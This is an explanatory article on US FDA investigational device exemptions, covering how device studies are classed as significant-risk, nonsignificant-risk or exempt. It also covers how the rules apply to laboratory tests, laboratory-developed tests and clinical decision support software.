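# Investigational Device Exemptions and Significant-Risk Determinations

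## What is an investigational device exemption?

An investigational device exemption (IDE) is permission under United States law to ship an unapproved medical device and use it on people in a clinical study. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates devices, administers these exemptions under a 1976 statute and a 1980 regulation. The company or researcher who starts a study (the sponsor) first judges whether it poses "significant risk", and an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human subjects, checks that judgment. If both conclude that it does not, the sponsor can begin the study without notifying the FDA. Otherwise, the sponsor must apply to the FDA before treating anyone.

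### Devices, classes and routes to market

FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* lists devices as simple as tongue depressors and bedpans and as complex as programmable pacemakers and artificial pancreas systems, along with blood glucose meters and laboratory test kits. The statutory definition covers any instrument, machine, implant, reagent or similar article whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A product that works mainly by chemical action in the body, or that the body must metabolize before it works, is more likely a drug. Because the definition depends largely on intended use, software without hardware can be a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, although Congress has excluded some software functions.

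In 1976 Congress divided devices into three classes, according to how much regulation is needed to give reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review by the health arm of the US National Academies, sets out the criteria. For a class I device, the general controls that apply to all devices are enough. A class II device needs more specific regulation, which was originally a performance standard and since 1990 has been any of a wider set of "special controls". Class III is for devices for which neither set of controls can give that assurance, and that either support life, prevent impairment of health or carry a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

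A device's class largely determines how it reaches the market. Most class III devices need premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews evidence that the particular device is safe and effective. Most class II devices need 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer notifies the FDA before marketing the device, and the agency decides whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Most class I devices need neither.

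Clearance is much less demanding than approval. The Institute of Medicine reported that from 1976 to 2009 the FDA found only 1 to 4 percent of each year's 510(k) notifications not substantially equivalent. It also reported that the agency had made clear from the outset that clearance was not a finding of safety or effectiveness. Few 510(k) submissions need clinical data, according to FDA's *Investigational Device Exemption (IDE)*, so most device trials support an application for premarket approval.

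### Why a trial needs an exemption

Before granting premarket approval, the FDA wants evidence from the device's use in people. Gathering that evidence requires shipping the unapproved device to clinics, and the law treats that shipment much like a sale.

The U.S. Code's *Premarket approval* section requires a class III device to have an approved application unless it holds an investigational exemption. Under a separate section, a new class III device with neither is "adulterated," a term that in this statute covers missing approval as well as contamination. The Code's list of prohibited acts bars anyone from sending an adulterated device into interstate commerce, or receiving one there and passing it on. For devices that need only 510(k) clearance, failing to give the required notice is itself a prohibited act.

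Congress included the exemption in the same 1976 law. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, directs the FDA to set conditions for investigational use by experts with suitable scientific training and experience. It opens by stating its purpose, which is to encourage the development of useful devices and, to that end, to maintain "optimum freedom for scientific investigators", as far as public health and ethical standards allow. Sponsors who want less review and critics who want more can both cite this sentence. The FDA copied the quoted phrase into the first paragraph of its regulation.

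### What an IDE lifts and what it leaves

The regulation, Part 812 of Title 21, lists the requirements that an IDE exempts a device from. The table follows that list as it appears in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, the government's online text of the rule, and uses the Act's section numbers.

| Section of the Act | What it governs for a device on the market |
|---|---|
| 502 | Misbranding, including false or misleading labeling |
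| 510 | Registration of the firm, listing of the device, 510(k) notice |
| 514 | Performance standards |
| 515 | Premarket approval |
| 516 | FDA regulations that ban a device |
| 519 | Records and reports to the FDA |
| 520(e) | Restrictions on sale, distribution and use |
| 520(f) | Good manufacturing practice, except design and development |
| 721 | Color additives |

The IDE rule replaces some of these duties with its own requirements. The misbranding section no longer applies, but the rule bans false or misleading labeling and requires a caution on the package that federal law limits the device to investigational use. Reports designed for a trial replace the ordinary reporting system. For instance, if an unanticipated adverse device effect occurs, the sponsor must evaluate it and report the results to the FDA, the reviewing IRBs and the investigators within ten working days, according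 to FDA's *FAQs about Investigational Device Exemption*.

A sponsor with an IDE need not run the full quality system that the FDA expects of a commercial manufacturer, but must still follow design and development controls. eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system* applies these controls to every class II and class III device and to a few class I devices, including surgeons' gloves and devices automated with software. The controls follow a clause of ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers.

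The table does not include the U.S. Code section on adulteration, so an IDE does not protect a device that a firm has packed in insanitary conditions. Under that section, a device also becomes adulterated if the sponsor, or any investigator using the device, fails to comply with an IDE requirement. The shipping ban then applies to the device again.

An IDE leaves the main protections for research subjects in force. Investigators must obtain informed consent, an IRB must approve the study and keep it under review, and the sponsor must monitor it. The sponsor also may not treat the trial as an early launch. Under the rule nobody may:

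- promote or test market the device before the FDA approves it for sale
- charge subjects or investigators more than it takes to recover the costs of manufacture, research, development and handling
- claim that the device is safe or effective for the purpose under study
- prolong a study unduly, for example after the data show that premarket approval cannot be justified

Advertising for volunteers is lawful, and the FDA expects the IRB to review the advertisements beforehand.

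The exemption covers the use of a device in an investigation, but the FDA can also allow a "treatment IDE", which lets doctors use the device on patients outside the trial who have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative. In both cases the file is largely confidential. Unless an IDE is already public, the FDA will not normally disclose that it exists before approving the device for marketing, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a given trial has one.

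### Who does what

A sponsor is the person or organization, such as a company, university or government agency, that initiates a study. If a company runs a trial with its own staff, the company is the sponsor and the staff are the investigators. An individual who both initiates and conducts a study, often a physician with an idea for a device, is a sponsor-investigator and has the duties of both. A foreign company needs an agent in the United States to act as sponsor on its behalf.

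The sponsor picks qualified investigators, gives them the plan and the results of earlier testing, monitors their work, secures IRB approval and, when the rule requires it, applies to the FDA. If the sponsor finds that an unanticipated effect makes any part of a study an unreasonable risk to subjects, it must stop that part within five working days of the finding and no later than fifteen working days after it first received notice of the effect.

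The investigator is the person who directly supervises the use of the device on subjects, or the responsible leader when a team does the work. Investigators are responsible for the safety of the subjects in their care and for control of the device, which they may not give to anyone outside the study. Before the study has its approvals, they may ask potential subjects whether they would be interested in taking part, but may not ask them to sign a consent form. Under the rule, a subject can be a healthy volunteer, a patient, a member of the control group, or someone who contributes only a specimen on which an investigator uses the device.

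IRBs can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it. An institution designates its own board, and the eCFR definition of "institution" covers device manufacturers as well as hospitals and universities. A site without a board can use an independent one that reviews studies under contract. Either kind of board has to meet the FDA's separate rules on membership and procedure. The FDA can also approve, modify or refuse an IDE application, withdraw an approval, and require an application for a study that the sponsor thought did not need one.

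### Significant risk, nonsignificant risk, exempt

How much of this machinery applies depends on which of three tracks a study falls into.

A significant-risk study is one whose device presents a potential for serious risk to the health, safety or welfare of a subject. The sponsor of such a study must submit an IDE application, and the study cannot start until both the FDA and an IRB allow it. A sponsor must also apply if it plans emergency research without informed consent, or if the FDA notifies it that an application is necessary.

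The rule considers a nonsignificant-risk study to have an approved IDE application, even though the sponsor does not submit one to the FDA. The sponsor must still meet "abbreviated requirements": label the device, obtain IRB approval after briefly explaining to the board why the device is not a significant-risk device, ensure informed consent, monitor the study, keep certain records, make certain reports, and observe the ban on promotion. They do not include the signed agreement that the full rule demands from each investigator. Studies of devices that the FDA has banned do not qualify for this treatment.

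The rule treats the application as approved only if the sponsor meets the listed requirements. If the sponsor promotes the device during the trial or never asks an IRB for approval, then under the rule's wording the study has no IDE, and the ordinary prohibitions on an unapproved device apply to it.

An exempt investigation falls outside almost all of the IDE rule. The name invites confusion, because an IDE exempts a device from parts of the Act, whereas an exempt investigation is exempt from the IDE rule itself. The exempt categories are:

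- devices already on sale before May 28, 1976, and devices that the FDA has found substantially equivalent to them, when investigators use them in line with their labeling
- diagnostic devices that meet conditions on invasiveness and on confirmation of the result by an established method
- consumer preference testing, and tests of modifications or combinations of marketed devices, if the aim is not to determine safety or effectiveness and subjects face no risk
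- devices for veterinary use only, and devices shipped solely for research on laboratory animals
- custom devices made to a physician's or dentist's order, unless someone is using them to gather safety or effectiveness data for commercial sale

The FDA notes that exempt studies still need IRB review and informed consent, and that the agency can still disqualify an investigator who breaks the rules. The exemption for cleared devices covers only studies that follow the indications in the device's labeling, so a study of a marketed device for a new indication falls under the IDE rule.

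### Why device class does not settle the question

The regulation's definition of a significant-risk device does not mention class, so a class III device is not automatically significant risk, and a device in class I or II is not automatically exempt from that label. Class reflects the controls that a type of device needs once it is on general sale, while the risk determination concerns what might happen to the people in a particular study.

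The clearest source of mismatch between a device's class and its risk is the treatment of new devices. As the Institute of Medicine describes, a device that is not substantially equivalent to anything on the market goes into class III automatically, whatever its dangers. A harmless new device would therefore start out in the same class as a heart valve. The FDA has a separate procedure, De Novo classification, for novel devices of low to moderate risk, which implies that not every device in class III by default is dangerous. A sponsor can therefore have a reasonable case for nonsignificant risk even when the device has no equivalent and is in class III only by default.

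A study of a moderate-risk device can also be a significant-risk study. Suppose a surgeon wants to try a cleared class II instrument in an operation that its labeling does not cover. The instrument is still class II, but the new use means the study is not exempt, and if a failure during the operation could seriously injure the patient, the study is significant-risk.

A device's class is still evidence of whether a study poses significant risk. The definitions of class III and significant risk both specifically include devices that support or sustain life, and a sponsor who proposes to test a class III implant as nonsignificant risk should expect hard questions from an IRB. But the sponsor cannot look up the answer in the FDA's classification database, because it requires a judgment about the study, which the sponsor makes first under this rule.

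## What makes a device study "significant risk"?

Section 812.3(m) of the IDE rule defines a significant-risk device through four alternative conditions, or limbs, and a device needs to meet only one. In the text that eCFR publishes, an investigational device is significant-risk if it:

- has an intended use as an implant, and presents a potential for serious risk
- is for supporting or sustaining human life, according to the claims that people make for it, and presents a potential for serious risk
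- has a use of substantial importance for diagnosing, curing, mitigating or treating disease, or for preventing some other impairment of health, and presents a potential for serious risk
- "otherwise" presents a potential for serious risk

Each limb concerns risk to "the health, safety, or welfare of a subject". They are referred to below as the implant limb, the life-support limb, the importance limb and the catch-all.

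All four depend on the phrase "potential for serious risk", which the rule doesn't define. Its definitions section covers twenty terms, including "implant" (a device meant to stay in a cavity of the body for 30 days or more, though the FDA can count shorter stays), but not "serious". It also sets no probability above which a risk counts and doesn't list injuries that qualify. The closest guidance is the definition of an unanticipated adverse device effect, which covers "any serious adverse effect on health or safety" as well as life-threatening problems and deaths. Since these are listed separately, a serious harm presumably need not be life-threatening.

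The word "potential" is even vaguer. A risk is already a possibility of harm, so a "potential for risk," read literally, would cover almost every device. But the FDA includes conventional laparoscopes, the cameras that surgeons insert through a small cut in the abdomen, among its examples of nonsignificant risk, even though they can puncture the bowel. The agency must be applying a threshold that isn't in the rule, and the only way to find it is to look at how the FDA has classified actual cases.

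### Why the definition has four limbs

The catch-all makes the other three categories logically unnecessary. Any device that presents a potential for serious risk is a significant-risk device, whether or not it is an implant, and an implant that presents no such potential qualifies under neither the implant category nor the catch-all.

The specific limbs of the definition may still help the reader identify the devices most likely to cause serious harm, which are those that stay in the body, keep someone alive, or are relied on for a diagnosis or treatment. A board that finds one of these features has reason to question the sponsor more closely before accepting its assurance that nothing serious can go wrong.

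The FDA seems to use them this way. One of its worked examples lists the conditions under which a sensor pad for the spinal cord would be nonsignificant risk. One condition is that the pad presents no potential for serious risk, which by the logic above should be enough. The agency adds that surgeons must not implant the pad and that it must not be of substantial importance in diagnosis or treatment. These additions make sense as warning signs that a reviewer should check separately.

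Each specific category in the definition also requires a potential for serious risk, so an implant is not automatically significant-risk. The FDA's examples of nonsignificant-risk devices include conventional implantable ports, which sit under the skin and give access to a vein.

### How the FDA applies the test

Most of these examples come from FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006), a guidance for sponsors, investigators and IRBs that replaced a 1998 version. The guidance is advisory, so a sponsor may take another approach that satisfies the law. According to the Federal Register (2006), the FDA put it into effect immediately, without first asking for public comment.

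The FDA starts with the proposed use of the device in the study, not the device alone. The rule uses the term "significant risk device," which encourages people to sort products into two categories, but the guidance refers to significant-risk studies. The FDA warns that even a device on its list of nonsignificant-risk examples could be significant-risk in a particular study.

Two contact lenses that look alike can differ in risk because of how long the wearer keeps them in. A study of lenses that people take out at night is nonsignificant-risk, but a study of lenses for continuous wear is significant-risk, because sleeping in a lens can cause injuries that doctors do not normally see with daily wear.

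If a study requires an operation that subjects would not otherwise have, the board should consider the potential harm of the operation as well as that of the device. In the spinal pad study, by contrast, investigators test whether the pad can detect electrical activity in the cord by placing it during an operation that the patient already needs to repair the cord. The operation is dangerous, but the patient would have it without the study. The study may therefore be nonsignificant-risk, as long as placing the pad does not, for instance, prolong or interfere with the surgery.

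The pacemaker example seems at first to contradict this. If a manufacturer changes the leads, battery pack or software of a pacemaker already on sale, the FDA considers a study of the changed model significant-risk, even if the new version may be safer than the old one. The ordinary danger of having a pacemaker counts here, even though the patients would have had one anyway, just as the spinal patients would have had their surgery.

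The two studies probably differ because the investigational article plays a different role in each. The pad is an extra, and if it fails the surgeon still repairs the cord. The changed pacemaker replaces the device that keeps the patient's heart beating properly, so if the new software fails, the article under study causes the harm. On this reading, the test covers any harm that the device and the study's own procedures could cause, even if the standard device could have caused the same harm. The FDA does not put it this way, but this reading fits both examples.

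A small change in protocol can make a study significant risk. For example, the FDA lists electroencephalography (brain-wave monitoring) as nonsignificant risk, including new ways of recording and analyzing the signal. The list also covers devices that measure how deeply a patient is anesthetized, provided that nobody uses their readings to set the dose of anesthetic. If the anesthetist does, a wrong reading can hurt the patient, even though the electrodes on the scalp are no more dangerous than before.

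A device's potential benefit does not affect whether its study is significant-risk. The FDA tells review boards to base that determination on how significant the potential harm is, and to weigh risks against benefits separately when deciding whether to approve the study. A trial of an artificial heart for patients who would otherwise die within days is significant-risk, even though the device may be well worth trying. A board can also reject a nonsignificant-risk study if it offers no worthwhile benefit to justify its small risks.

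The significant-risk determination leaves out the device's benefit and how it compares with the marketed device, so sponsors cannot base their arguments on either. Sponsors have the most reason to be optimistic about these points, since they would be unlikely to run the trial unless they expected the device to work and to improve on what doctors use now.

### What the lists of examples show

The FDA attached two lists of devices to the guidance, a short one for nonsignificant risk and a much longer one for significant risk, which it arranged by medical specialty. It gave almost no reasons for individual entries. Some of the closest neighbors are these:

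| On the nonsignificant-risk list | On the significant-risk list |
|---|---|
| Low-power lasers for treating pain | Surgical lasers; dental lasers for hard tissue |
| Electrical incontinence devices that stay outside the body | Implantable electrical incontinence systems |
| Conventional long-term, implanted and intravascular hospital catheters | Other catheters for general hospital use |
| Replacements for the small bones of the middle ear | Cochlear implants; implantable middle-ear hearing devices |
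| Ureteral stents, which hold open the tube from kidney to bladder | Biliary stents, which hold open the bile duct |

The lasers and the incontinence devices are classified as expected, but the stents' classifications are harder to explain from the definition alone. Both stents are tubes that hold a duct open inside the body, and either can cause an infection if it becomes blocked or displaced. The FDA may have relied on clinical experience that it did not write down.

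Experience would also explain how the catheters are classified. A catheter that sits in a large vein for months can cause a bloodstream infection, which is serious by any ordinary standard. The word "conventional" distinguishes the catheters listed as nonsignificant risk. Other entries have similar qualifiers, such as dental fillings in "traditional" materials and designs, tampons of cotton or rayon only, and contact lens solutions whose active ingredients have a history of use in the eye. A familiar design's record seems to count in its favor. A sponsor with a new coating on an old catheter therefore cannot simply point to the list, because the coating may take the device out of the conventional group.

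The significant-risk list includes several ordinary pieces of hospital equipment, such as tracheal tubes, epidural needles and devices for cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A blocked tracheal tube, for example, can suffocate a patient within minutes. Components of the water treatment systems for dialysis are also on the list, though they never touch the patient. During dialysis, a thin membrane separates the patient's blood from large volumes of treated water, so a contaminant that gets past a filter can reach the blood. The list also includes units for storing and transporting donated organs, which are used before the recipient is on the operating table.

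Some entries on the FDA's lists depend on duration of use, but their cut-offs do not follow the rule's 30-day definition of an implant. General urological catheters are on the nonsignificant-risk list for short-term use, meaning under 28 days. For devices that block the urethra to prevent leaks, the limit is 14 days. A sponsor who assumed that a device used for under 30 days is not an implant, and so not significant risk, would misclassify a three-week study of a urethra-blocking device if the FDA holds to its list.

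Other entries on the FDA's list have conditions. Magnetic resonance imaging is nonsignificant-risk within parameters that the FDA has specified, and electrical nerve stimulation through the skin is nonsignificant-risk for pain other than chest pain. *Research with Medical Devices*, a Stanford review board page updated in June 2026, has a shortened list that includes magnetic resonance imaging, nerve stimulation and electroencephalography but omits the limits on scanner settings, chest pain and anesthetic dosing. A researcher who reads only that list would conclude that a study basing anesthetic doses on brain waves is nonsignificant-risk, although the FDA's entry suggests the opposite. Stanford also tells its researchers to judge the proposed use and not the device alone, which should catch the error.

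### Whether the 2006 guidance still stands

The FDA does not appear to have replaced or revised the 2006 guidance. Its website still listed the document as final in February 2026, and Stanford's page uses the same criteria.

No revision appears in the agency's published plans either. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists twenty documents that its device center planned to finalize, draft or keep under construction, and none concerns risk determinations. For fiscal 2027, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the center's priority lists included seven guidances to finalize and one to draft, on generative AI.

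These plans are good but not conclusive evidence. The FDA Commissioner's office issued the 2006 guidance jointly with the device center, so a revision could begin outside the center's plan. The agency might also skip public comment again, as it did in 2006.

In October 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on submitting IDE applications through an electronic template, according to *FDA drafts guidance on submitting IDEs via eSTAR ahead of transition* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The Priority Review's *FDA draft would require IDE applications for device trials to come in* (2026), a news article that software drafted and an editor checked, adds that the template asks the applicant to confirm that the study is significant-risk. The template does not change the test for significant risk. Only sponsors who have already decided to apply will see the question, so it cannot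 catch a study wrongly classed as nonsignificant risk.

### Minimal risk is a separate test

IRBs also use the term "minimal risk", which doesn't mean the same thing as nonsignificant risk. eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* defines research as minimal risk if the likelihood and size of the harm or discomfort are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations and tests. The FDA shares this definition with its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, and it applies to many kinds of research, including studies without a device.

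The minimal-risk test counts discomfort as well as harm, and a board can apply it by comparing a study with a blood test or a day at home. The significant-risk test concerns only serious harm and has no such benchmark. Many studies are therefore nonsignificant-risk but well above minimal risk.

The *Tip Sheet* for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco lists drawing blood from a vein, recording a heart trace, ultrasound, and magnetic resonance imaging at 3 tesla or less as typical examples of minimal-risk research. The list does not include imaging studies that need general anesthesia or sedation for research purposes. Magnetic resonance imaging and one kind of ultrasound also appear on the FDA's list of nonsignificant-risk devices, so the categories overlap. But the FDA's list also includes laparoscopes and ureteral stents, which are not part of daily life.

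The tests also have different consequences. The sponsor of a nonsignificant-risk study doesn't have to apply to the FDA, while minimal risk affects how the board handles the study. If a study poses minimal risk and involves nothing that normally requires a signed form outside research, the board may let subjects take part without signing a consent form. Minimal risk is also a condition for expedited review, which doesn't require a meeting of the full board. The FDA says a device study must be both nonsignificant-risk and minimal-risk to be eligible for expedited review. A board that confused the two tests could approve a stent study without discussing it at a meeting, or send a nonsignificant-risk study to the FDA because it was slightly riskier than daily life.

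### One device, two answers

A company might propose to test whether an inflatable leg cuff, with a small pump that sets the pressure, relieves sore calves in healthy runners. Each volunteer would wear it for ten minutes after a run, at roughly the pressure of a tight sock, and could take it off at any time.

The cuff stays outside the body, so it does not meet the implant criterion, and the company does not claim that it supports life. Treating soreness that fades within days is hardly of substantial importance to health. The remaining criterion covers any other device that presents a potential for serious risk, so the board should ask what happens if the pump jams and keeps inflating. If a valve opens or the runner can undo a strap, the worst likely result is a bruise, and the study is nonsignificant-risk.

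Now suppose the company wants emergency physicians to tighten the same cuff above a bleeding wound, in patients who are awake and have consented. The cuff is still not an implant, but the company now represents it as a way to keep people from bleeding to death. If it leaks, the patient may die, and if it stays tight too long, the patient may lose the leg. The cuff therefore meets the life-support limb, and the study needs an FDA application. It also meets the importance limb, because stopping a hemorrhage is an important treatment and the potential for serious harm is the same.

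Rewording its claims so that the cuff merely "reduces blood loss" would not help the company avoid this. It could then dispute whether the life-support criterion applies, because that criterion depends partly on claims, but the catch-all would still cover the danger to the patient, which has not changed. Showing that the cuff leaks less often than the tourniquets already on ambulances would not help either, for the reason given in the pacemaker example.

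The runners' study can also become significant risk without any change to the cuff. If the company recruits people who have a blood clot in a leg vein, squeezing the calf could push the clot toward the lungs, and the catch-all applies. Or the company might keep its healthy runners but, to get better data on blood flow, have a radiologist thread a catheter into an artery and inject dye before and after each session. The board has to count the catheter's risk as well as the cuff's, so the study would probably have to go to the FDA.

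## How is the test applied to diagnostics and software?

A laboratory test works on a sample of blood or tissue, and diagnostic software works on data, so neither needs to touch the patient. They cause harm when a doctor or patient acts on a wrong result. A study of such a product can therefore be significant-risk under the importance limb or the catch-all, and the sponsor must work out what would happen to a subject after a wrong result.

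In *In Vitro Diagnostic (IVD) Device Studies* (2010), a set of answers for companies that study tests, the FDA treats a laboratory test error as a significant risk if the resulting misdiagnosis or wrong treatment could threaten the subject's life, permanently impair a body function or permanently damage the body's structure. A false positive can lead to needless invasive treatment, or to distress if the disease is grave. A false negative can delay treatment, discourage a follow-up visit and help an infection spread. That spread can harm people outside the study, although the rule's definition mentions only risk to "a subject".

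FDA's *Investigational IVDs Used in Clinical Investigations of Therapeutic Products* (2017), a draft guidance on tests in drug trials, adds that only the potential for serious risk matters, not the likelihood of harm. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with FDA's listing of laparoscopes as nonsignificant-risk. The approach makes more sense for tests, because a sponsor often runs the study to find out how often the test is wrong.

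### The diagnostic exemption

Most studies of laboratory tests never get as far as a risk determination. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Guidance Regarding Obtaining Risk Determinations for Investigational IVDs* (2018) reported that the majority have historically been exempt under section 812.2(c)(3) of the rule. This exemption covers a diagnostic device whose label warns that it is for investigational use only and that its performance is not established. The testing must also meet four conditions, which eCFR sets out:

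- it is noninvasive
- if it needs an invasive method of taking samples, that method does not pose a significant risk
- its makers do not design or intend it to send energy into a subject's body
- nobody uses it as a diagnostic procedure without confirming the diagnosis by another, medically established product or procedure

A device is noninvasive in this technical sense if it neither pierces the skin or a mucous membrane nor goes past certain points in the body's openings, such as the pharynx at the back of the mouth. But an ordinary blood draw from a vein counts as noninvasive, and so does the use of samples left over from a patient's normal care.

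Because the rule deals with sampling separately, a sponsor can presumably take a small skin biopsy and keep the exemption. The FDA's examples of sampling that presents significant risk are a biopsy of a major organ, general anesthesia, and a line into an artery or large vein. New X-ray and ultrasound machines don't qualify for the exemption because they introduce energy, though a study of a scanner can still be nonsignificant-risk.

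The confirmation condition is the most demanding. The FDA reads it to mean that investigators must base every subject's treatment decisions on an established method, such as a bacterial culture or a test the agency has already cleared. The experimental result should not influence the subject's care until the result of the established method is available.

Suppose a company wants to study a ten-minute throat swab test for strep. The doctor swabs the throat twice, sends the second swab for culture, and prescribes nothing until the result comes back. The study is exempt because the swab goes no further than the pharynx, the test introduces no energy into the patient, and the culture confirms the diagnosis.

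If the doctor starts antibiotics as soon as the rapid test is positive, the study loses the exemption, even if a culture confirms the result two days later. The company would then have to argue that the study poses nonsignificant risk. Penicillin occasionally causes a fatal allergic reaction, so a board that took the FDA's words about likelihood literally might hesitate to agree, even though a few days of unnecessary antibiotics seems a minor harm.

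The FDA's example of a study that does not qualify for the exemption involves a test that detects a virus at the earliest stage of infection, before the body has made antibodies. If the established tests all detect antibodies, they will be negative in the patients the new test finds, so they cannot confirm its results. The FDA suggests that the sponsor consider whether the study qualifies as nonsignificant-risk instead. A study is also not exempt if no established method exists and doctors use the experimental result to choose treatment.

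The exemption is therefore easiest to get for tests that do what existing tests do, perhaps faster or more cheaply. A test that finds disease earlier than any other can't qualify while doctors act on its results, although its sponsor may be able to study it on stored samples without reporting the results to the patients' doctors.

### Tests that choose a treatment in a drug trial

Many newer drugs work only in patients who have a particular biological marker, so drug companies often use a laboratory test to decide who enters a trial. If the test is investigational, it needs its own risk determination. For example, a test approved for measuring the protein HER2 in breast cancer is investigational in a trial that uses it to decide which lung cancer patients should get the drug trastuzumab. The FDA wrote the 2017 draft partly because it worried that sponsors and review boards overlooked such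 cases. The agency's website still marked it as a draft in April 2026.

A company that wants to try an unapproved drug on people files an investigational new drug application (IND), the drug counterpart of an IDE application. The IND does not cover a test used in the trial. If that test is significant-risk, the part of the trial that uses it cannot start until the FDA has also approved an IDE.

To judge a false result, the FDA suggests asking whether:

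- the result could lead subjects to forgo or delay a treatment that is known to work
- it could expose them to greater dangers than the control treatment or ordinary care would
- existing knowledge links the marker to the drug's effects closely enough for an error to matter
- the test needs an invasive sample that ordinary care would not

The FDA's example of significant risk is a test that selects patients for a very toxic drug that doctors expect to work only in people with the marker. A false positive exposes someone to the drug's side effects with no prospect of benefit. The error matters less if the drug has few side effects. It may also matter less if patients have run out of other options, because it does not keep them from an effective treatment.

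This seems to differ from how the FDA treats pacemakers, where a sponsor cannot argue that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. The reason is probably that a faulty pacemaker injures the patient directly, while a faulty test sends the patient to one treatment instead of another, so the harm can only be judged by comparing the two treatments. That comparison does not consider whether the new test is more accurate than the old one.

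The FDA also links risk to the part the test plays in the trial:

| Use of the test | The FDA's general view |
|---|---|
| Deciding who can enroll | An error can mean needless toxicity or worse treatment |
| Predicting serious reactions, and so how closely to monitor a subject | Potentially higher risk |
| Setting a dose, when too much or too little could do serious harm | Likely higher risk |
| Dividing subjects into groups before randomizing each group | Generally lower risk |
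| Analyzing samples later, with no effect on treatment | Lower risk in most cases, and possibly exempt |

Dividing subjects into groups by test result is less risky because subjects within each group have an equal chance of getting the drug or the control treatment. A wrong result puts someone in the wrong group for the analysis but does not determine which treatment they get. The number of subjects and the phase of the trial do not in themselves affect the significant-risk determination.

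A test can also become significant-risk during a trial. A company might at first use the test only to sort subjects into groups, then find that the drug helps just one group and restrict enrollment to patients who test positive. The test result then determines who gets the drug. If this change makes the test significant-risk, the company needs an approved IDE before using it in the new way.

The informed consent form must describe the foreseeable risks of a wrong result, but the FDA notes that a subject's consent does not reduce those risks.

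### The streamlined process for cancer trials

Since October 2019, cancer drug sponsors have been able to get the FDA's risk determination on a diagnostic test along with its review of the drug. FDA's *Investigational In Vitro Diagnostics in Oncology Trials* (2019) describes an optional process in which the sponsor marks the IND form and includes information about the test in the trial protocol. The drug reviewers consult the agency's device staff and decide, within the 30-day IND review, whether the test is significant-risk, nonsignificant-risk or exempt. They report the decision in the letter that lets the drug study proceed. If the test is significant-risk, the FDA also uses the letter to ask the sponsor to submit an IDE application and wait for its approval before starting the trial.

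The sponsor has to describe the test, how its results will be used, the patients, how common the marker is among them, and the type of sample. The sponsor generally does not have to supply detailed data on the test's performance. This fits the view that the determination depends on what an error would do to a subject, and that accuracy should be assessed in the IDE review.

The process covers only new INDs for cancer drugs, so a sponsor cannot use it when an amendment to an existing trial changes the test's role. Such a change may make a nonsignificant-risk test significant-risk. The process also excludes trials that require a potentially dangerous biopsy to determine who can enroll. In those cases, the sponsor can separately ask the FDA's device staff for a determination.

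### Laboratory-developed tests after the 2025 ruling

All of this applies only if the test is a device, and a federal court has held that laboratory-developed tests (LDTs), a large group, are not devices. An LDT is a test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA long claimed authority over LDTs but mostly chose not to enforce device requirements against them. In 2024, after Congress had declined to pass a law on the subject, the agency issued a rule that would have phased in those requirements for most LDTs over four years.

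In March 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck down the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests (LDTs). According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the court held that LDTs are not devices under the statute, and the FDA did not appeal. The service concluded that, in practice, the ruling removes most, if not all, LDTs from FDA regulation.

The IDE rule applies only to investigations of devices. If an LDT is not a device, a study of it is neither significant-risk nor nonsignificant-risk, and its sponsor does not need the diagnostic exemption. FDA's *Investigational Use Laboratory Developed Tests FAQs*, which appears to date from the 2024 rule, points sponsors to that exemption and to the nonsignificant-risk track. That advice assumes that LDTs are devices, a view the court rejected.

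*FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, instead describes a return to the status quo, in which the FDA exercises "enforcement discretion" over LDTs. An agency can exercise discretion only over something it has the power to regulate. Under the old status quo, the FDA did not generally require clearance for LDTs, but its 2017 draft applied the IDE rule to tests in drug trials regardless of who made them. On Haynes Boone's account, the duty to follow the IDE rule might survive for an LDT that selects patients, whereas on the Congressional Research Service's account it no longer exists.

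The court's reasoning supports the Congressional Research Service's position, but a district court's decision does not bind other courts. The question was still open in July 2026, when Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) discussed proposals for new legislation and the authority that the FDA "likely" retains.

Drug sponsors can be surer that the FDA still regulates tests that fall outside the definition of an LDT. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Court Blocks FDA's Final Rule on LDTs* (2025) gives the example of a test that more than one laboratory offers. A company that has three hospitals run the same test should therefore assume that the IDE rule applies. The FDA can also oversee an LDT under its drug rules, which let reviewers ask for data on a test that selects subjects and halt the trial if the test is too unreliable to select subjects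 for a toxic drug. The ruling does not remove this power, which does not depend on the test being a device.

### When software falls under the rule

Software raises the same threshold question, but here Congress answered it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded some programs that help clinicians make decisions from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on January 6, 2026, explains how the agency reads the exclusion.

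A program must meet four criteria to be excluded. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that it must not analyze medical images or signals. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in research ethics, it must also work with medical information, including patient data and trusted clinical references, and support the clinician's decision without driving it. Finally, clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not "rely primarily" on the software, a phrase quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

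A program that reads mammograms is therefore a device, even if it explains its results well. A program that searches treatment guidelines and shows a doctor the relevant passages is probably not one. A program that turns a patient's records into a risk score without giving reasons is likely to fail the last criterion. CITI Program adds that tools for patients and caregivers are generally devices, which matters for chatbots.

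The IDE rule does not apply to software that is not a device, even if the study takes place in an intensive care unit. If the software is a device, the sponsor cannot avoid the rule by promising never to sell it. The FDA made this point about laboratory tests in a 2017 draft, and the rule covers any clinical investigation of a device's safety and effectiveness. It might not cover a study that tested only whether nurses found the screen easy to read.

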